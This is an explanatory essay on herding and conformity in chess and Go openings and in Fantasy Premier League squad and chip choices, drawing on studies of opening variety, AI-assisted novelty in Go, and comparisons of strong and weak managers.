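Lappo and colleagues suggest that engines explain why chess players seem to avoid popular moves while Go players follow them. Elite chess players have had strong engines since the late 1990s, and opponents can now work out how to answer a surprise move within seconds of the game ending, so the same surprise seldom works twice. Go has many more possible openings, and until recently its programs were too weak to help professionals. A Go player could make a popular first move and hope to outplay her opponent later.

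The contrast also depends on each team's standard for conformity. By the 2014 estimates, an otherwise average Go player who has opened with the 4-4 in half of her own recent games has a 42% chance of playing it if 30% of all recent games began with it, and a 65% chance if 70% did. Popularity clearly makes her more likely to play the move, but the chess model would count choices like hers as anti-conformist, because she plays it more often than the crowd when it is rare and less often when it is common. If her own use had risen to 70% along with the crowd's, her chance would be about 74%, which is conformist by either standard.

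### Four centuries of Go openings

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. He defined an opening as the first two moves, one by each player, and counted rotated or mirrored versions as the same opening. Games that share these two moves tend to resemble one another over the first 50 moves.

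The records contain 256 such openings, but eight of them account for 90% of the games and 49 for 99%. A simple count would give an opening played once the same weight as one played thousands of times. Beheim therefore calculated the effective number of openings, which is the number of equally common openings that would give the same variety. Beheim multiplied each opening's share p by the natural logarithm of p, added up the results, changed the sign, and raised e (about 2.718) to that power. Four openings with equal shares have an effective number of 4, but if one has 70% of games and the others have 10% each, the effective number is 2.6.

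The figure for the whole collection is 11.1. It combines openings from different centuries, including some that disappeared long ago, so it doesn't show how many were in use in any one year. Beheim also tracked variety over time, repeatedly drawing 100 games from each period so that years with more records would not seem more varied. Variety rose in the 1970s and early 1980s, then fell to a low in 1996 and to its lowest point in 2012.

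Variety declined while the number of professionals was growing. It had peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now. Beheim found that players had once formed many small groups who mostly played one another, and that a few large groups later replaced them. He suggests that in a well-connected population good ideas spread faster but alternatives disappear sooner. This pattern is consistent with players copying one another, but online play and searchable databases arrived over the same period and gave players the same evidence as well as more chances to imitate.

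Some of the earliest agreement was certainly spurious herding, because a rule in the 17th-century Chinese games fixed the positions of the first four stones. In the early 1950s it became standard to give White extra points to make up for going second, so Black could no longer play as defensively. This rule change also gave many players a reason to change their openings at the same time.

One episode looks more like prestige bias. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised an eighth move that was gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate. The move soon vanished from professional play. Players may have deferred to him, or his explanation may have convinced them that the move was bad.

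### After AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at Go. Programs stronger than any human soon became available to everyone, and professionals began studying with them. Beheim found that the variety of human openings rose moderately. He also found that the year-to-year change in the mix of openings jumped in 2018 but later returned to its level before AlphaGo, and that no new family of openings appeared.

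In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not already in the records. That move should come later as records accumulate, but after 2016 it came noticeably earlier.

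They also used a strong program to judge the moves. If the program estimated a 52% chance of winning with its own choice and 49% with the human's, the human's move lost 3 percentage points. Before the new programs, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, even though familiar moves had also improved by about 0.6 points.

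The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the game. Suppose 100 games begin with the same two moves, and each leaves the known sequences at move eight in a different way. By Beheim's measure, all 100 games have the same opening, while Shin and colleagues would find 100 new sequences. Beheim also looked at moves three to five and found a similar brief jump, but more can change after move five.

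Copying can even increase novelty. Suppose a program recommends a new sixth move and every professional adopts it. The first game to include it departs from recorded games at move six. The next game repeats the move but may depart from the records at move seven or eight, because nobody has yet explored what follows. On the old, well-studied line, players might have stayed within the records until move 12.

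Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' choices. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's preferred move, and these also improved, as did moves after the 20th, by which time 99% of games had left the known sequences. Novelty still increased when the researchers added 600,000 moves from simulated games to the records from before the change. That would be only 10,000 games at 60 moves each, so players could still have copied many sequences that were not in the simulated games. The improvement in later moves is better evidence that players learned something general.

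Access to the programs probably caused much of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison of Go players: those serving in the Korean army, who could not use the new tools, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. It also cites a study that found younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Neither finding shows whether players became more alike.

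Even when people learn something from a program, they may not pass it on. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) had people solve route-planning puzzles in chains of eight, each after seeing the previous player's solution. In some chains, the second player was an algorithm. This helped the next person do better, but the benefit soon disappeared because people were less likely to copy routes that began with a large loss. Something similar could have shortened the programs' effect on Go openings, though a Go player can consult a program again before every game.

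The programs also provide a rare test of whether people need to copy one another to agree. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Beheim points out that it came to play many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions. Because it had no human games to imitate, this agreement must have come from the game itself, so the popular human openings were probably not just long-lived fashions.

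The history of Go suggests the same conclusion. Brinkmann and colleagues cite work showing that, over 300 years of games, human moves increasingly matched the choices of a self-taught program similar to AlphaGo Zero. For most of that time, players had no such program to copy. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when people could use one, so some of the later agreement is probably due to copying.

### Comparing stronger and weaker players

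The Go studies cover professionals and other high-level players, and Lappo and colleagues' chess players all had ratings of at least 2000. The records are therefore useful for studying how strong players behave, but they provide little evidence about whether strong players converge more than weak ones. Researchers often exclude weaker players deliberately. *Quantifying the complexity and similarity of chess openings* (2022), for example, leaves out online players rated below 2000 because these players may reach some openings by chance.

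Chassy and Gobet compared chess players of different strengths, using 76,562 games from 2008 between players rated 1600 to 2399. They counted how many moves passed before someone departed from the sequences in a standard database of openings. Stronger players followed the known sequences further. Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

A good player could work out some of those moves herself, but nobody is likely to rediscover that many, so much of this must be copying. When weaker players leave a known sequence, they have usually forgotten it or never learned it. A master may leave it on purpose, to surprise her opponent with a new move she has prepared. Counting departures alone would not distinguish the two.

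Online games cover a wider range of ability. Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2023), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, studied 123 million games by almost a million Lichess users. They used blitz games, in which each player typically has three or five minutes, and divided the players into four equal groups by rating. Experts varied their first move less than beginners did and used fewer main openings, but they played a wider range of variations within those openings.

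Most of these figures measure how much one person's openings vary from game to game, so they are little help in judging whether people agree. If ten experts each play a single opening, and no two choose the same one, none of them varies but they all disagree. A group of ten beginners who each switch evenly among those ten openings would have the same overall mix as the experts, despite far more variety in each person's games.

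The replies that White players faced are more informative. Lichess matches people of similar strength, and few pairs meet more than five times, so the variety of replies depends largely on how much opponents differ from one another. For most common first moves, beginners met the least varied replies. This suggests that stronger players agree less, at least at that point in the game, perhaps because beginners all learn the same few simple answers. But Chowdhary and colleagues also note that experts play more games, which gives them more chances to meet unusual replies.

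Differences between rating groups would be hard to interpret if the best opening depended on a player's strength. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) tested this by having a chess engine play itself at several restricted strength levels. The researchers found no reliable sign that the relative value of openings changed with strength, although they could have detected only fairly large effects. They warn that the results don't show which openings are best for people.

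In the video game Heroes of the Storm, two teams take turns choosing characters, called heroes, before they fight. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) compares 11,034 games from an organised league with 1.94 million from the public ranking ladder, where teammates usually have not planned together. The effective number of heroes, calculated the same way as for Beheim's openings, was 60.5 in the league and about 76 on the ladder.

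The researchers had thought that organised teams might try more of the heroes, since players would no longer just pick their favourites. They suggest that the teams instead converged on choices known to work, and that some of the variety on the ladder came from habit and mistakes. League teams may well be more skilled, but they also practise together and can plan their choices in advance, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to skill.

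## Fantasy football managers and the template team, since 2021

Fantasy football allows a more direct comparison of strong and weak players than chess or Go, because everyone chooses from the same list at the same time. In Fantasy Premier League, any number of managers can own the same footballer, and two can have identical squads. In most American fantasy leagues, managers draft or bid for athletes, and only one manager in a league can own each athlete (Paul and Sotamaa, 2024, *What Fantasy Soccer Offers Game Studies*).

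Each week a manager picks eleven of her fifteen footballers to earn points and names one as captain, whose points count double. In the 2018/19 season she could replace one footballer a week without penalty, or save that change for the following week. She lost four points for each extra change.

Managers also had a few single-use bonuses, called chips, and could play only one in any week. The bench boost counted points from all fifteen footballers, and the triple captain tripled the captain's points. The free hit let a manager field a different squad for one week. The wildcard allowed unlimited permanent changes, and each manager had one for each half of the season.

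Timing matters because clubs sometimes have to reschedule matches. A normal week has ten matches, but in 2018/19, week 33 had six, and week 35 had 14 because some clubs played twice.

### How alike the best squads were

In a March 2021 journal article, O'Brien and colleagues measured the overlap between squads using Jaccard similarity. Two squads with nine footballers in common contain 21 different footballers between them, so they score 9/21, or 0.43.

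They sorted the 901,912 managers into four groups by final rank.

| Final rank | Managers in the data | Average points, whole season | Average points, first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,490 | 88 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 8,493 | 2,413 | 85 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 83,897 | 2,311 | 77 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 808,522 | 2,150 | 63 |

Even the lowest group did better than most people, since the game had several million managers.

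The researchers drew 100 squads at random from each group, averaged the similarity of the pairs, and repeated this 10,000 times, because comparing every pair of squads would have meant about 400 billion comparisons a week. Average similarity rose with rank. It also went up and down during the season, as managers converged on a template and then moved apart again.

To identify the template, O'Brien and colleagues counted how many squads contained each pair of footballers, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the footballers into four groups. The three small groups together made up the template. The smallest usually contained only the most widely owned footballer.

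The most popular footballer often changed first among the best managers. In week 1, it was Sergio Agüero among managers who finished in the top 10,000 and Mohamed Salah among the rest. Agüero took over in the third group in week 2 and in the lowest group in week 3. Aaron Wan-Bissaka, a defender in his first season who cost only £4 million, led in the top two groups by week 6, in the third by week 8 and in the lowest by week 15.

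We would expect this if weaker managers copied stronger ones. But weaker managers could also have noticed for themselves, several weeks later, that Wan-Bissaka was cheap and played regularly.

### The same bonus in the same week

The groups differ even more clearly in their use of chips. In week 35, 79.4% of managers who finished in the top 10,000 played the bench boost, compared with 28.9% of the rest. The table shows the most popular week for four chips among the top 1,000, and the share of each group that played the chip that week.

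| Chip and week | Top 1,000 | 1,001 to 10,000 | 10,001 to 100,000 | 100,001 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hit, week 32 | 79% | 68% | 40% | 10% |
| Second wildcard, week 34 | 79% | 68% | 42% | 11% |
| Bench boost, week 35 | 86% | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Triple captain, week 36 | 51% | 42% | 27% | 10% |

Two managers picked at random from the top 1,000 played the bench boost in the same week about 74% of the time, compared with about 9% for two managers from the lowest group.

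The first three rows are parts of one plan. Week 32 had 15 matches, so a free hit let managers fill a temporary squad with footballers who would play twice. They then used the wildcard to build a squad for week 35, which had 14 matches and in which all fifteen of their footballers would earn points. The top 1,000 averaged about 7 points fewer than the lowest group in week 34, but 31 more in week 35.

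Anyone who studied the schedule could have worked out this plan alone. But it is also easy to explain in an article or podcast, and the records don't show where each manager got it.

### Sorting managers by their results

O'Brien and colleagues grouped managers by their final rank in the same season, which can make the leaders' squads look alike even if nobody has any skill. Suppose 1,000 managers have squads that score the same apart from the captain. Each picks one of ten captains at random and keeps him all season, so about 100 managers have each captain. The managers who picked the highest-scoring captain finish in roughly the top 100 places.

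Two managers picked at random from all 1,000 have the same captain about 10% of the time, while two picked from the top 100 nearly always do. A researcher who saw only the final table might conclude that the best managers had all recognised the best captain.

Luck elsewhere in the squad weakens the effect. Suppose the best captain scores 50 points more than the other nine, who all score the same, and the rest of each squad's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50. Then about a third of the top 100 have the best captain, still more than three times the share among all managers.

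The managers in this example picked their captains before the season began, so the eventual leaders would already agree before the first match. The same problem therefore applies to the similarity of the best managers' squads in the first week, which O'Brien and colleagues found particularly interesting. The top 1,000 averaged 88 points that week, and the lowest group averaged 63. Good preparation could explain that gap, but some managers must also have reached the top partly because they were lucky with their first squads.

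The same applies to consistency, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a sign of skill. The top 1,000 outscored the lowest group in 35 of the 38 weeks. But the two groups finished an average of 340 points apart, so the top group had to score about 9 points more per week on average, whether through skill or luck.

Sorting explains much less of the agreement about chips. Managers in the top 1,000 who played the bench boost in week 35 earned about 27 points from it, compared with 12 to 15 for those who played it in one of the next three weeks. It took 2,385 points to finish in the top 10,000 and 2,464 to finish in the top 1,000, so the number of managers fell by a factor of ten over 79 points. At that rate, if the right timing was worth 15 extra points, it would make a manager about 1.5 times as likely to reach the top 1,000.

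About 29% of all managers played the bench boost in week 35. If this were the only advantage they gained from timing, they would make up about 39% of the top 1,000, but they made up 86%. Many of them had probably planned their other chips well too, which would raise the 39%. They could see the advantage of week 35 in advance, so their success was not just a lucky guess. The timing of chips is therefore better evidence than the choice of squads that well-prepared managers converge.

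Hobbyists have run into the same problem. In Fantasy Football Geek's *fantasy premier league team analysis 10 top*, a manager compares leading players with contributors to the site but admits that it was unfair to pick the contributors by how they had finished. Two contributors ended the season with equal points, although one followed the template and the other ignored it.

### Managers with long records

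Sorting managers by earlier seasons avoids this problem, and several seasons are a better guide to skill than one. Managers' results in 2017/18 and 2018/19 correlated at 0.42. If skill never changed and every pair of seasons correlated this strongly, managers' averages over five seasons would correlate at 0.78 with their averages over another five. But older results are less useful, because the correlation with 2018/19 fell to 0.30 for the season four years earlier and to 0.14 for the season twelve years earlier.

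Commercial forecasts also suggest that luck greatly affects where a manager finishes in a single season. FPL Review's *Elite 1000 Overview* describes 1,000 managers chosen before the season using several kinds of past data. The typical member would be expected to finish between about 50,000th and 70,000th. Managers who had finished in the top 10,000 the season before would on average be expected to finish around 250,000th. According to the Premier League, one champion, Jonas Sand Labakk, had never before finished in the top 120,000, though he was a child in many of those seasons.

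Some fans publish the squads of managers with long records. *All-time Top FPL Managers Template Team* (De Carvalho, 2026) tracks the 50 managers with the best career records. On 6 November 2026, their median rank for the current season was only 241,810, so they were not chosen for that season's results, yet their squads were very similar.

| Footballer | Owned by the 50 | Owned by all managers |
|---|---|---|
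| Haaland | 98% | 79% |
| Palmer | 98% | 28% |
| Konsa | 80% | 23% |
| Barry | 48% | 8% |
| Bentley | 28% | 1% |

De Carvalho's full list covers the 25 footballers most popular among the 50. Its percentages imply that two of these experts, picked at random, shared about eight footballers on average, a similarity of about 0.36. Two managers picked from the whole game shared only about 2.5 of the same 25. They would also have shared some footballers not on the list, but they could match the experts' similarity only if about 14 such footballers were each in nearly two-thirds of all squads and in few of the experts' squads, which is very unlikely.

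This is a small group on one date, but it suggests that skilled managers converge. Other evidence comes from the start of the season, before any results could have influenced their choices. Oscar (2026), in *FPL Experts Team*, looked at the squads held on 21 August 2026 by managers with 403 top-10,000 finishes between them. Of these managers, 74% owned the goalkeeper Kinsky and 61% owned Verbruggen, compared with 21% and 19% of all managers.

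Prices may explain why these managers agreed. Oscar notes that Kinsky and Dubravka were the cheapest pair that guaranteed a goalkeeper every week. A manager who wants to spend as little as possible on goalkeepers could find this pair without copying anyone. By November, only 28% of De Carvalho's 50 managers owned Kinsky. The two lists may include different people, but the change fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that templates come and go.

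### Abandoned squads and personal tastes

Some of the difference between strong and weak managers is due to many weaker managers quitting. O'Brien and colleagues treated unplayed chips as a rough sign that a manager had quit, and estimated that 85% of the managers in their data stayed active. In the lowest group, about 16% never played the bench boost chip, compared with 0.1% of the top 1,000.

At that rate, about 30% of pairs in the lowest group include at least one manager who may have given up. If pairs of active managers had an average squad similarity of 0.40 in every group, and pairs with an abandoned squad averaged 0.20, the lowest group's average would be 0.34, even though its active managers agreed as much as the best ones. Abandoned squads matter less in the first week because managers have not had time to lose interest.

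They also explain little of the difference in chip use. Of the managers in the lowest group who ever played the bench boost, only 31% played it in week 35.

Skonto Rigga (2021) warned that "ghost teams", which nobody updates, distort ownership figures for the whole game. But these teams can't explain all of the gap in De Carvalho's figures. Active managers could have owned Palmer as often as the 50 did only if about 71% of all squads were abandoned and none of those included him. For Bentley, the figure would be about 96%.

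Personal tastes also make squads less alike, because fans support different clubs. Kotrba (2025) studied 500 people who played a fantasy game based on the Premier League between 2010 and 2015, and found that fans were more likely to pick footballers from their favourite club, even when this was not the most profitable choice. Managers who ignored their loyalties would become more alike without copying anyone, and would probably score more points.

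### Shared advice and copying

Managers can also agree because they use the same forecasts. *OpenFPL* (2025) presents a free forecasting method, built only from public data, that is about as accurate overall as the leading commercial service. Two managers who put its forecasts into the same program for choosing squads could end up with the same fifteen footballers without knowing of each other. Paul and Sotamaa note that managers also use artificial intelligence models and betting markets, and that some skilled managers have made careers of giving advice.

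Direct copying is also easy. FourFourTwo's *Three lessons you can learn from the FPL squads of the elite* presents the favourite picks of more than 250 managers who have each finished in the top 10,000 at least five times. Fantasy Football Fix lets customers see successful managers' squads live, including their latest transfers and captains.

The website Thick Accent reports that 4,611 managers had exactly the same squad and substitutes. People choosing separately would hardly ever agree on all of that, so most of them probably copied a published squad or used the same program. They made up less than 0.05% of the game's more than ten million entries. The count doesn't show whether they were mostly strong or weak managers.

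Decisions made in the same week are a better test of copying among experts, because the game hides transfers until the weekly deadline. In one week, 30 of De Carvalho's 50 managers bought N. Jackson and 35 sold João Pedro. They could not have copied these transfers from the game, but they may have responded to the same news, such as an injury, or discussed their plans elsewhere. Similarly, Fantasy Football Geek's *GW35 Elite Manager Analysis* found that 17 of 20 leading managers had played their free hit in the same week.

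To separate these explanations, researchers could choose managers by past record and note when each makes a transfer. If many buy the same footballer soon after a famous manager reveals his squad, but few did so just before, they are probably copying him. If they buy at about the same rate before and after, they are more likely using the same information. The comparison would work best in weeks without injuries or other important news around the time of the reveal.

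### Protecting a rank

Managers who are doing well have another reason to own what their rivals own. Suppose 90% of a manager's closest rivals own a footballer, and 80% have made him captain. Those rivals earn an average of 1.7 times his points. If he scores 10, she falls 17 points behind on that footballer if she doesn't own him, or 7 behind if she owns him but has a different captain. She may make up the difference with her other choices, but she can avoid the risk by making him captain too.

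In Fantasy Football Geek's *fantasy premier league managers*, one manager describes following the favourites in captaincy polls "to avoid rank damage". He is herding, but he may do this without believing that other people know more than he does. The wish to protect a rank is less likely to explain why experts agree in August, when nobody has one yet.

Even experts can do worse by trying to stand out. In the Premier League's *FPL experts' lessons learned from the 2024/25 season* (2025), Az Phillips blames his disappointing year on having "tried too hard to be different" and being slow to buy sensible players who were already scoring points.

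But the popular choice can also fail. Fantasy Football Scout reports a week in which more than 80% of the managers then in the top 10,000 chose a captain from Manchester United who earned them almost no points. Because so many had made the same mistake, each of them lost little ground to most of the others.
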